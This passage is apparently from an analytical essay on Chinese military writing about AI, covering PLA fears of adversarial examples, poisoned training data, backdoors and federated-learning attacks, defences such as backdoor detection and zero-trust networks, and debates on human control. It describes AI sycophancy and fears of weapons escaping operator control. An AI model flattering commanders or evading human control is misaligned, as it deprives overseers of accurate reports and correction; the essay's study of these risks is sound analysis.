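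An officer might compromise between the two by approving one particular launcher before the drone enters a jammed area, or by letting the drone attack only within a certain area and time. But approval can go out of date. If the launcher drives away and a bus parks in its place, the drone has only its own model to tell them apart.

The defender can prepare for either rule. If enemy drones turn back when they lose contact, jamming alone is enough to stop them. If they carry on, the defender can jam them and then show them decoys, with no officer watching who might notice the mistake.

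## What Chinese authors fear for their own AI, and how they would protect it

The attacks described so far would also work against Chinese AI, and some Chinese authors admit this. Most of what readers of English know about these authors' fears comes from two studies of Chinese writing, one by Bresnick for CSET and one by Wang and colleagues for RAND. The studies largely agree on the technical weaknesses but disagree on whether Chinese military authors worry that AI could escalate a war or escape human control.

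### What the two studies cover

Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, for articles from 2020 to 2022 and found 130 about military AI. He read them all and analysed the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or fielding the technology. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 give no affiliation.

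He looked for titles and abstracts that paired AI with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons", "strategic stability" or "weapon". (His appendix prints the Chinese word for "deterrence" beside "nuclear weapons", probably by mistake.) An article on how AI could upset nuclear deterrence would easily match these terms, but an engineer's article on poisoned training data would match only if its title or abstract mentioned weapons. The sample therefore probably contains too much about escalation and too little about technical attacks.

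Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles, including news and commentary, from January 2024 to July 2025. They started with a few journals and added others until they had 16, nearly all covering engineering, computing or weapons technology. They also searched PLA Daily and Chinese state television for views on AI. They acknowledge that they could read only the abstracts of some journal articles.

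### Fears of deliberate attack

Neither study counts how many authors share each fear, but Bresnick's endnotes give some idea. For fears about deliberate attacks on AI, he often cites only one article. Both times he mentions adversarial examples, he cites Zeng Zilin's August 2020 article on the American army's use of AI, which appears in 13 of his endnotes. It was published in 国防科技, the journal that later printed Tong and Huang's work on intelligent attack and defence.

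In December 2024 an author of the same name, probably the same person, co-wrote an article on the "fog of war" for Xinhua, China's state news agency. Wang and colleagues cite it for the fear that an enemy could deceive the PLA's AI with fake signals, maps and videos. For example, a route-planning program given a false map might send a column towards a bridge that does not exist. The fear had spread from a specialist journal to a national news agency. But if the same person wrote important sources for both studies, the studies confirm each other less than they seem to.

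Other authors in Bresnick's sample warn that an enemy could contaminate training data until a system makes errors or becomes useless. They add that the more data a military holds, the harder that data is to protect. This is a problem for the PLA because authors in the same body of writing also complain that it has too little data.

An enemy who got into the right computer could also tamper with the algorithm directly. Suppose a targeting program reports every object that scores above 0.80 for "missile launcher". An intruder who raised that threshold to 0.99 would make the program miss most launchers. Engineers who checked only the training data and the model's parameters would find nothing wrong, because the intruder changed neither.

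One author worries about intrusions that nobody detects. If commanders know that an enemy has entered one of their 50 servers but not which one, they have reason to doubt the models on all 50. They might shut down uncompromised systems or keep using a corrupted one. PLA authors in the sample cite a 2011 cyberattack on American drone operations at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as proof that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable.

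Authors in the RAND sample also fear backdoors, and several worry about mistakes that no enemy causes. A March 2025 article in PLA Daily warned of AI "hallucinations", which are false statements that a language model produces as if they were fact. Because such a model produces words that are likely to follow one another, it may name a plausible town when an officer asks where an enemy brigade is, even if it has no record of the brigade. Another PLA Daily article warned of "information cocoons", in which officers see only what an AI system selects and overlook other explanations. Some scholars fear errors so unlike human ones that officers would not think to look for them.

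PLA Daily printed similar warnings earlier, in 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper printed that year and found that 132 discussed military AI. Some warned that chatbots such as ChatGPT give only random answers on military subjects outside their training data, and that an enemy could contaminate that data.

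### Why scarce data makes a model easier to fool

China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and authors in Bresnick's sample doubt that the PLA has enough combat data to train intelligent weapons. Exercises produce some data but are smaller and less intense than real combat, and simulations take time and money. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data was still on paper, so other units could not train models on it. The PLA's services also find it hard to share their data with each other.

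War would not necessarily provide usable training data. Most models can learn from an example only after someone has labelled it, and in battle the enemy tries to cause labelling mistakes. Takagi found the same concern in PLA Daily, which said that reconnaissance and intercepted communications produce plenty of data, but that the data is unlabelled and enemy deception mixes the false with the true.

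A model that learns from few examples may rely on a detail that has little to do with the target. Suppose an army has 40 photographs of an enemy missile launcher, all from two exercises in which a generator trailer stood next to it. Because the trailer is in every photograph, the model may learn to look for it instead of the launcher. The enemy can then hide a launcher by parking its trailer elsewhere, or fake one by putting a trailer beside a shed. With 4,000 photographs from many places, the trailer would often be missing and the model would have to learn what the launcher looks like.

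A small set of data is also easier to poison, as the example of the lorry recordings showed.

The shortage varies by type of operation. In the work Wang and colleagues read, researchers single out underwater sensing, which has few datasets, and complex air combat. A machine might also have to act without an operator's help in these settings.

### Why testing misses weaknesses

Good testing could find such mistakes before an enemy does, but authors in Bresnick's sample complain that the PLA lacks standards for testing AI-enabled weapons, that tests are expensive, and that some tests are dangerous. They also accept that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter.

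The expense matters because it takes many tests to show that a weapon rarely fails. A weapon that fails 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 60 tests in a row. After 60 tests without a failure, testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the weapon fails less than once in 20 uses. To be as confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

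Those figures apply only if wartime conditions resemble the tests, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Suppose a model identifies vehicles correctly in 99% of randomly chosen test scenes and fails only when low sun shines on snow. An enemy that discovers this weakness can move its vehicles on snowy mornings, when the model fails most of the time.

In adversarial testing, one team plays the enemy and searches for inputs that a model gets wrong. Engineers then add these inputs to the training data with the correct labels, retrain the model and let the team try again. The model gets better at resisting the attacks that the team thought of, but it often becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary images and may remain vulnerable to other attacks.

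Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou, who study how well intelligent missile seekers resist jamming, want China to create standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles. A seeker is the part of a missile that finds and follows the target. If two factories test their seekers on the same data, the PLA can compare the results. But a factory that knows the data can tune its seeker to pass, and an enemy who steals the data learns which attacks the PLA expects.

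Some authors want manufacturers to test each part before combining them, and then to test the whole system. Both steps are necessary. A system that needs all five of its parts, each of which works 95% of the time, works only 77% of the time. A drone that passes every test alone may also behave differently in a swarm, where it reacts to its neighbours' errors.

### Getting more from little data

Many of the proposed remedies for scarce data are ordinary machine-learning methods. Bresnick reports the use of transfer learning, in which engineers start with a model that has already learned a similar task. For example, a model trained on millions of photographs of civilian vehicles already recognizes wheels, windows and shadows, so it may need only a few hundred pictures of tanks. Researchers in the RAND sample apply a related method to radar images, adapting an existing model with only a few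 examples of each target.

Building a new model from an existing one saves data, but the new model may inherit a backdoor. If the PLA starts from a public model, an enemy can also download it and use it as a substitute for the PLA's model when designing adversarial examples.

Synthetic data is another option. A simulator can place a tank in 10,000 scenes and label every image correctly, because it sets the tank's position. However, the model may learn the simulator's mistakes. If every simulated engine is uniformly hot, the model may fail to recognize a real engine with cool patches.

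In the work that Wang and colleagues read, PLA researchers also combine learning algorithms with game theory, including for simulated dogfights between drones. Training a program against another learning program can expose weaknesses in its tactics without any combat data. But each program faces only the tactics that the simulator allows, so if the simulator has no decoys, neither will learn to deal with them.

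Some authors in Bresnick's sample suggest hiring commercial firms to process data, or combining data with human knowledge in a form that machines can use. Hiring firms could make training data cheaper and better, but would give more outsiders a chance to alter it.

Federated learning might help where services have difficulty sharing data. Each participant trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. *Survey of Backdoor Attack and Defense Algorithms Based on Federated Learning*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, points out that the server cannot see how each participant produced its changes. A malicious participant can exploit this to corrupt the shared model.

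Suppose ten bases train a model together. For one parameter, nine bases send a change of +0.1 and the tenth, which an enemy controls, sends −0.9. The average is zero, so the tenth base cancels out the other nine. If the server took the median instead, it would still get +0.1. But it would also ignore a base the enemy doesn't control if that base had unusual data, such as the only one that records submarines in deep water.

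### Finding backdoors

PLA institutions have published several papers on defending models against backdoors. In *Overview of Backdoor Attacks and Detection in Intelligent Software*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024) review attacks, detection and defence from a software engineering perspective. They work at the Army Engineering University, as do Kang and Li, so researchers there write about both attacking and protecting AI. The review mainly describes benefits to the software industry and does not concentrate on weapons.

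An engineer can look for a backdoor by measuring how much of an image has to change before the model gives it a particular label. If it takes about 300 changed pixels to get most aircraft labelled "bomber" or "transport", but only 12 to get any aircraft labelled "friendly fighter", those 12 pixels may be a trigger. The method needs access to the model and some clean images, and it works less well if the trigger is large or complicated.

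Wang and colleagues report that scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are, but this description is probably too broad. The paper by Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) is titled 人工智能后门防御评估方法及其架构研究, "Research on Evaluation Methods and Architecture for AI Backdoor Defence", and its abstract presents a framework for comparing defence methods under the same standards. Xie, Li and colleagues work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a technology centre of PLA Unit 32178. The PLA often uses unit numbers as cover names, so the centre could belong to the Army Research Institute.

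A common standard is useful even if it does not rate weapons. Suppose a backdoor works on 95% of images that contain the trigger, and the model correctly identifies 92% of ordinary images. One defence cuts the attack's success rate to 10% but lowers accuracy on ordinary images to 80%. Another cuts the success rate only to 25% but leaves ordinary accuracy at 91%. A researcher who reported only the attack's success rate would prefer the first defence, while a commander who expected few backdoors might choose the second.

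Such comparisons use backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. A defence that removes all of them may still miss one planted by a foreign intelligence service, which would presumably know the published defences.

### Checking sensors, networks and records

A second type of sensor can expose a decoy, but this requires good sensors and software that can combine their readings. Authors in Bresnick's sample doubt that China has enough of either. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance wrote in January 2020 that domestic sensors were well below the best foreign ones. He also said the industry feared that the trade dispute with the United States would make the most advanced technology impossible to obtain.

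Some authors would make up for poor quality with large numbers. If nine sensors each identify a target correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is correct 90% of the time. But if all nine are the same kind of camera, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. The commander would then see nine sensors report the same false target and might trust the result more.

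In 2021, Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang proposed protecting military communications with a "zero-trust" approach. On many older networks, an intruder who gets past the outer defences can reach most of the computers inside. On a zero-trust network, every user and device must prove its identity for each request and can reach only what it needs. An intruder who takes over a supply office computer should not be able to open the folder where engineers keep a targeting model.

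This limits the damage from an intrusion but cannot establish whether the data is true. A drone with valid credentials can send a genuine photograph of an inflatable missile launcher. The checks also take time and usually depend on a working connection. If jamming cuts a unit off from the server that confirms identities, the unit has to stop or continue with weaker checks.

Other authors recommend blockchain, which protects records by linking them. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each record's contents. Changing even one pixel in a stored image produces a different hash. Each new record includes the hash of the one before it, and several computers keep copies. To alter an old training image unnoticed, an intruder would have to recalculate the hashes in every later record and replace the copies on most of the computers.

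Blockchain does not protect against data that was false from the start, and it would have stored the misleading lorry recordings unaltered. Its usual advantage is that it lets people who do not trust one another share records without a central authority. The PLA has a central authority, so it could probably get much of the same protection by storing signed hashes on a few well-guarded servers.

Some Chinese authors would also use blockchain to guarantee data transmission on a contested battlefield. This seems less promising, because computers cut off from each other by jamming cannot keep their copies of the blockchain identical.

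Rules for handling data may be more useful. They could require units to record which sensor produced each image, when and where, and who labelled it. If engineers later discovered that an enemy had staged a convoy on a particular day, they could remove that day's images and retrain the model. The rules alone would not reveal the deception, and they would work only if busy units kept complete records.

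The Chinese authors Bresnick cites also want common standards for algorithms, networks and equipment, so that systems from different factories can work together. Standardization makes it easier to fix a known flaw in every system at once, but it also makes an undiscovered flaw more useful to an enemy. If every drone uses the same recognition model, one camouflage pattern may hide a vehicle from all of them.

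Neither study reports that a PLA unit has put any of these defences into service. Bresnick's evidence on standards ends in 2022, and conditions may have changed a good deal since then. The recent guidance on how units collect, label and track data suggests some progress in that area. The PLA also created an Information Support Force in April 2024, which Wang and colleagues describe as responsible for its network information system. The force could run defences such as zero-trust networks, but its existence does not show that it does. Procurement notices for adversarial tests or backdoor detection would be better evidence of adoption.

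### Escalation and loss of control

The two studies differ most clearly on dangers that go beyond a system's own failure. Bresnick writes that most of the scholars he cites expect new technologies to harm strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or race for new weapons. Some fear that AI systems will escape control, that unreliable weapons will make war between great powers more likely, or that fast cyberattacks will set off a wider conflict. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or "uncontrolled AI agency" in PLA publications.

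Much of the difference over escalation probably comes from what each study sampled. Bresnick's search terms favoured articles about deterrence and strategic stability. Most of the articles he cites on escalation and loss of control appeared in international relations or general scholarly journals, such as *Foreign Affairs Review* and *Global Review*. None of the 16 journals on RAND's list is of this kind. An article in *Acta Armamentarii* on how drones should divide up targets is unlikely to discuss how a nuclear crisis might begin.

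The choice of journals does not explain everything. In 2022, one of the 16, *Command Information Systems and Technology*, published an article on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and early warning, which Bresnick cites. RAND's researchers also searched PLA Daily, where Takagi had found many warnings from 2023. These included warnings about unmanned weapons that act against their operators' intentions, unintended first strikes, and operations that move too fast for political leaders to contain a crisis. Takagi counts the articles on each of four uses of AI, including 40 on military decision-making, but gives no count for these warnings. They may have been brief remarks in articles that were mostly enthusiastic about AI.

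The studies may be describing partly different things when they discuss loss of control. The Chinese writers Takagi and Bresnick study mostly mean a weapon that malfunctions or stops obeying its operator. RAND's researchers work at a centre devoted to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), so by "uncontrolled AI agency" they probably mean AI that pursues its own aims. An author could worry a great deal about a drone that ignores an order to return without ever considering AI with aims of its own.

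Political limits on what authors can publish may also matter, since it is presumably safer to write that American AI could cause a war than that China's could. Wang and colleagues found one clear warning about escalation, a September 2024 article in PLA Daily in which three authors wrote that AI-enabled weapons could start an arms race and make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. In Chinese official language, this phrase usually means the United States.

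Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest in these dangers, discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or leave the subject to civilians. If they lacked interest, the articles from 2020 to 2023 would be hard to explain, unless opinions changed quickly. Civilians do write about such risks, but so do some PLA authors. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, whom Bresnick identifies as PLA-affiliated, discussed escalation in *Foreign Affairs Review* in 2022.

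Internal discussion is hard to rule out. The RAND researchers also found no PLA articles about making AI politically reliable, though the Party probably cares about that subject. A topic's absence from open journals is therefore weak evidence of what PLA officers think.

Some of the concern in Bresnick's sample may also come from abroad. A reviewer of his study pointed out that Chinese defence analysts rarely discuss how a cyberattack could lead to armed conflict, and that one author he cites may have been repeating an American argument.

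Researchers could test these explanations by repeating Bresnick's search on articles from 2024 and 2025. If warnings about escalation were roughly as common as before, the choice of journals would explain most of the disagreement. If they had largely disappeared, a change in opinion or in what authors are allowed to publish would become more likely.

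## The case for human control

Many PLA writers who describe AI's weaknesses conclude that a human commander must make the final decision. They argue that an enemy can fool a model in ways its designers did not foresee, so engineers cannot prepare it for every trick. A commander, they argue, can notice that something does not fit even when the trick is new.

Suppose a model reports 40 tanks in a wood, and the camera images and heat readings look right. But the commander knows that the only bridge on the way there collapsed last week, and doubts that 40 tanks could have crossed the river since. The model had no information about the bridge, so training it on more pictures of tanks would not have helped.

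The commander catches this trick by using information the model lacks. People without such information are also easy to fool, as were the German officers who expected a landing at Calais. The example shows that the model needs checking, which is a weaker conclusion than that a person must decide. Engineers could do part of the checking by giving the model a list of usable bridges. To show that a person must decide, an author has to claim that the list will always be incomplete, or give another reason.

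### Three grounds for control

Chinese texts, and foreign accounts of them, tend to mix three reasons for keeping people in control. The vulnerability argument is that people can catch errors that an enemy causes in a machine. The responsibility argument is that only a person can be morally and legally responsible for killing. The Party argument is that the Communist Party commands the army, so nothing outside its control should decide when or how the army fights.

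Better machines would affect each of these arguments differently. If decoys fooled a targeting model less often than they fooled officers, the vulnerability argument would support letting the model decide. The responsibility argument would still hold, because nobody can put a model on trial, however accurate it is. The Party argument would depend on whether the leaders trusted the model more than they trusted their officers.

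The arguments also call for different kinds of control. To catch a decoy, an officer has to examine the particular target, with enough time and some independent information. To take responsibility, a commander may only need to approve a plan and set its limits, as commanders already do for artillery strikes they never see. For the Party to stay in command, its leaders have to decide whether to fight and be able to call a halt, but they can leave individual targets to others.

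### PLA writing from 2017 to 2024

The idea goes back at least to 2017, when Zhang Fengpo published an essay on the human role in military AI. Lim, a political scientist in Japan, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and reported the results in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

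That increase mostly reflects growing coverage of AI. The number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the number linking AI to command roughly tripled. The claim about human authority therefore appeared in about the same share of articles on AI and command in 2025 as in 2018. Lim counted keywords and phrases, so some of the 153 articles may make the point only in passing.

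These articles usually argue for human control on grounds of responsibility. One from 2025 argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war, which would be true even if no enemy ever deceived a machine. The articles treat control as flexible. They distinguish between humans in, on and out of the loop, and describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy but can still intervene. "Final authority" may therefore mean only supervision.

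A PLA Daily essay of 31 December 2024 also cited creativity as a reason for human control. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the essay argued that AI works within fixed algorithmic boundaries and rarely responds in an original way, while commanders can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. It recommended that "humans plan and AI executes". The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) presents this as the PLA's own preference, but a single newspaper essay cannot establish that.

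This was probably the "brain in a vat" essay by Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, and Qin Fangfei, which appeared on the same day. Wang and colleagues cite it for the argument that models cannot take responsibility for actions, so their users must ask suitable questions, know the models' limits and establish who is accountable. The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment in which a brain kept in a vat receives artificial signals and cannot tell that its world is false. Similarly, a model whose only inputs come from decoys cannot detect the deception.

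Having humans plan and AI execute would do little against decoys, because the commander sets the aim, the area and the rules in advance, and the machine then encounters the decoy on its own. This division of work fits the responsibility argument much better, since it is clear whose plan it was.

*The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) gave sailors a similar lesson on what military AI can and cannot do. It was part of a series in the newspaper *People's Navy* meant to help naval personnel understand intelligent warfare.

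### Training officers to overrule AI

A PLA Daily commentary from April 2025, described by Singer and Graham in Defense One, makes the clearest case for human control as a defence against deception. It warns that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in a model's training data.

A model's bias can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose a model learned from exercises in which the enemy usually attacked from the east. It rates warnings from the east more highly, so the commander sends most of the drones there. The drones bring back more data about the east, and retraining on that data strengthens the original bias. An enemy who knew about the bias could exploit it by attacking from the west.

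The commentary's remedy was to train commanders to judge when to trust AI and when to overrule it. It proposed adding deception scenarios to simulations and holding war games between people and machines in which operators practise recognizing and rejecting bad advice. Control here means keeping an officer in the loop to accept or reject each recommendation.

A later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between the operator and the tool. In the war games it describes, the software imitates an enemy's behaviour and quickly produces possible courses of action. Instructors can then see when officers override a wrong algorithm and can give their reasons. The reasons are useful because an officer may reject bad advice by luck, while one who can give a reason, such as "there is no bridge", has learned something that will help next time.

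"Consistency" is a risky aim, though, because an officer could look consistent in a war game either by understanding how a model reaches its conclusions or by having merely adopted the model's picture of the battlefield. Understanding the model makes an officer better at spotting a false conclusion, while merely adopting its picture makes an officer worse at it.

Scoring such a game is harder than it sounds. In an invented example, a system gives 200 pieces of advice, 40 of which the organizers have spoiled.

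| Officer | Spoiled advice rejected (of 40) | Good advice rejected (of 160) | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Suspicious | 30 | 60 | 130 |
| Selective | 20 | 8 | 172 |

An instructor who counted only successful overrides would reward the suspicious officer, who catches the most deceptions but makes the fewest right decisions.

The result also depends on how often the enemy deceives the machine. If only two of the 200 pieces of advice were bad, the selective officer would make about 189 right decisions, while an officer who always followed the machine would make 198. Overruling might still be worthwhile if following one bad recommendation could lose a whole battery and rejecting a good one meant only a missed shot. But officers who train against constant deception may become too suspicious for ordinary operations. An enemy could encourage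 this with a few obvious decoys, so that officers ignore correct warnings.

Singer and Graham write that PLA leaders "are drilling their own teams" to spot when their machines are wrong. However, the commentaries only propose such war games, and Singer and Graham name no unit that has held one. They describe an air force drone regiment's decoy drill but do not say that an AI gave the pilots advice they had to reject.

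Other Chinese proposals are about AI education in general. Researchers cited by Wang and colleagues want a standard set of AI courses and a library of example cases in which people and machines work together. One group suggests temporarily sending PLA personnel to major national construction projects that use AI, so they gain practical experience. They would learn how such systems fail by accident, but not how they fail when an adversary tries to deceive them.

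### When the commander shares the machine's mistake

A person can catch an error only if they have some way to detect it. In the example of the wood, the commander could catch it by knowing about the bridge, but a commander who sees only 40 red symbols on a screen has nothing to compare them with.

Software that combines readings from several sensors can make this worse. Suppose a camera's reading makes it 70% likely that an object is a tank, and an infrared reading makes it 80% likely. A program that starts from even odds and treats the two readings as independent will report 90%. If the heat comes from a heater in a decoy, the infrared reading is worthless and the right figure is 70%. The commander sees only "tank, 90%", with no sign that the number depends on the infrared reading.

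Human review works best when the person and the machine make different mistakes. If a machine is wrong on 10% of targets and an officer with separate information is wrong on 20%, both will be wrong on only 2%, as long as their errors are independent. If the officer simply accepts the machine's answer, both will be wrong on 10%. Officers may do this even when they have contrary evidence in front of them, a tendency called automation bias.

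Chinese authors often describe this problem in different terms. The April 2025 commentary calls it dependence on technology, and the earlier PLA Daily warning about "information cocoons" describes much the same habit.

In June 2026 PLA Daily also warned about AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The journalist Liu Zhen reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the article attributed the problem to how developers train models and the feedback people give them. If human reviewers give higher marks to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. A commander who expects an attack in the north might ask for evidence and get a list of troop movements that omits those in the south.

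Sycophancy in AI systems also undermines the case for human control. Automation bias leads an officer to adopt the machine's judgment, but a sycophantic system repeats the officer's own view, which the officer then takes as confirmation. An enemy could exploit this by building a deception around what the commander already believes.

The article lists wargaming among the activities at risk, alongside command and intelligence assessment. This is a problem for the remedies proposed in April 2025, which rely on war games to teach officers when to disagree with a machine. If the software adapts to its users, the officers may get little practice in disagreeing with it.

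The June article bases its case for human control on a vulnerability that exists even without an enemy. The problem starts with the user's own prejudices, so the article does not conclude that human judgement is enough.

Chinese researchers' main reply to such worries is better training. A 2025 article in PLA Daily, which Wang and colleagues cite, compares equipment to a violin and argues that it matters less than the player's skill. Chinese researchers also want AI systems to present options in a form that makes good decisions easier. Some would adapt the options to, for example, the user's field or the current step in the OODA loop. Adapting advice to a user's job is sensible, but a system that also learns the user's opinions could become sycophantic.

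A simpler precaution would be to have officers write down their own assessment before seeing the machine's, which would keep the two judgements separate. But this would take time, and in May 2021 PLA Daily was already describing decisions based only on commanders' experience as slow.

The argument also assumes that PLA officers have good judgement, which the PLA itself doubts. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for things that some officers struggle to do. Wang and colleagues' list of these includes assessing a situation independently, making their own operational decisions and dealing with the unexpected. An officer needs all three abilities to recognize a deception and act on it. These weaknesses are a good reason to train officers, but they undercut the claim that officers' judgement is already a dependable safeguard.

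Some foreign analysts reach a similar conclusion about what the PLA needs. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, argues that tactics generated by algorithms could fail against an opponent who acts unexpectedly, and that jamming or adversarial attacks could force PLA commanders to decide without reliable AI. Officers who had practised only with a working system would be poorly prepared for that.

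Taiwan faces the same problem. Chang Chih-wei recommends that its forces use AI decision aids within a system of mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and junior ones choose how to achieve it. A junior officer who is free to change the plan can act on a suspicion immediately.

### He Lei and China's official positions

Texts written for foreign audiences base the case for human control much more on responsibility. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that Lieutenant General He Lei called in September 2024 for the United Nations to restrict the use of AI in war. Singer and Graham add that he wanted life-and-death authority to stay with humans. Global Times' *China, US must strengthen risk management* (2024), which covered his speech that month at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a security conference, identifies him as a former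 vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences. His view carries weight, but it is not a government commitment.

Cheung thinks the call gives a misleading impression of Beijing's intentions, because China is developing military AI. One of his examples is ChatBIT, a system for open-source intelligence and military questions, which researchers at He's own academy built from Llama, a model from the American company Meta. ChatBIT does not contradict He's position, since an army can use AI to summarize documents and still have people decide whom to kill. But those people may decide badly if the summaries are wrong.

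The government's own positions differ in the grounds they give and in what they mean by control.

| Text | Ground | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| He Lei, 2024 (personal view) | Morality | Decisions to kill |
| Position paper on military AI, 2021 | Humanitarian law, ethics | Weapon systems, which people must be able to stop |
| UN working paper on autonomous weapons, 2022 | Humanitarian law | Weapons, at some point during the mission |
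| US–China statement, November 2024 | Prudence and responsibility | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence Ministry statement, March 2026 | Ethics, accountability, fear of losing control | "All relevant weapon systems" |

China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented the 2021 paper at a UN conference on conventional weapons. He also said that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules on AI warfare*. Because the PLA expected to trail the United States in military AI, China had an interest in such limits regardless of its ethical views.

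The 2022 working paper is more precise. It describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once they start, attack indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that go beyond human expectations. On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, so the paper permits much more than its language suggests.

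Few militaries would want a weapon that met the definition. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets would fall outside it if the operator could recall the drone, even over a radio link that an enemy could jam. A drone that mistook a bus for a missile launcher would probably fall outside it too, because a weapon designed to tell targets apart that fails to do so is not indiscriminate in the usual sense. The definition therefore does almost nothing about weapons that an enemy can deceive.

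The November 2024 statement followed a meeting between Xi and President Biden in Peru. According to the White House, both agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Dossier*, give two different accounts of what this means. In one, Triolo describes an agreement that bars AI from nuclear command and control, which goes further than the published wording. Under that wording, AI could still detect incoming missiles, rank targets and draft options, as long as a person made the final decision.

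Wortzel, a retired American army colonel, calls the nuclear promise hollow. He argues that it doesn't cover conventional war, and that decisions about strategic strikes already depend heavily on data sorted by AI. He gives no source for the second claim. If he is right, the promise has the same weakness as human control over a drone strike. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a false warning may have no independent way to check it.

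On 11 March 2026 the Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that people must keep "human primacy" in military AI and keep all relevant weapon systems under their control. He was answering a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran (China Daily, 2026). According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he warned against giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death" and against "technological runaway", and mentioned the film *The Terminator*. He feared that AI would escape human control, but he does not seem to have mentioned deception. He also did not say whether control meant approving each strike.

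The statement was partly a criticism of the United States. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reported more PLA commentary on American wartime AI at about the same time. Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported that in April, PLA Daily used the war against Iran to urge the PLA to adopt AI faster. Faster adoption is compatible with human control if control means setting the plan or supervising, but the two are harder to reconcile if a person has to examine every target.

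In September 2026 China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI. They could use it to clarify what each means by human control in conventional war, which the nuclear statement does not cover.

### The Party and its officers

The Party has an obvious interest in who controls weapons. Its representatives in military units, the political commissars, share decisions with commanders. Wortzel writes that officers' fear of acting without the commissars' approval slows decisions. This concern with control might lead the Party to distrust weapons that act alone. Jinghan Zeng, an academic, told a UK parliamentary committee that most Chinese systems were probably not fully autonomous and still involved "a heavy element of human control".

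Yet PLA Daily rarely gives Party command as a reason to limit AI. In Lim's sample, arguments about commanders and operations outnumber arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because an argument made in professional language can have a political purpose. Party command is therefore still a plausible motive. Officers who say that only commanders can bear responsibility are also defending their own authority, whether against algorithms or political officials.

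It could also lead the Party to prefer machines. Lim discusses a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who suggest that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI to make up for weak officers. A leader who worries more about disloyal generals than about decoys might well choose a program that follows orders. But Recorded Future (2025) warns that models trained to follow Party ideology could make PLA intelligence analysis less objective.

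Recent purges have made human judgement scarcer at the top of the military. Xi was removing the most experienced commanders while PLA Daily was still calling commanders irreplaceable. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

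Lim argues that the purges also damage the data military AI depends on, because frightened officers tell their superiors what they want to hear. Suppose ten battalions each report that 45 of their 50 vehicles work, when only 35 do. A planning model would then use a total of 450 working vehicles when the army has only 350. Systems that rely on sensors, such as target recognition systems, are much less exposed to this problem.

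A commander who knew those battalions might realize that the reports were too good. This is a strong argument for human judgement, but the fear that produced the false reports also discourages anyone from correcting them. Lim found about 340 PLA Daily articles that connect AI with training data or data quality, but none that blames political pressure for bad data. The leadership does know that units invent results, since disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Units could also fabricate the results of war games on overruling AI by telling officers beforehand which advice was false.

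Holding officers responsible may discourage them from overruling a machine. An officer who wrongly rejects its advice bears the blame alone, while one who follows it can say that the system recommended the strike. Under leaders who punish failure, following the machine is often safer for an officer, even one who suspects a trick. The training that PLA Daily proposed would be more useful if the PLA also protected officers who overrule a machine for good reasons but turn out to be wrong.

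## The case for faster autonomy

Many PLA authors see the time an officer takes to check a machine's advice as a weakness. They expect the advantage to go to the side whose machines find and strike targets fastest, with people approving less of what the machines do. Speed is their usual argument for autonomy. Other arguments are based on what can go wrong: a weapon cut off by jamming must operate without human direction or be lost, a model that learns slowly remains vulnerable to the same deception, and an officer's judgment may be worse than the software's.

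### The argument from speed

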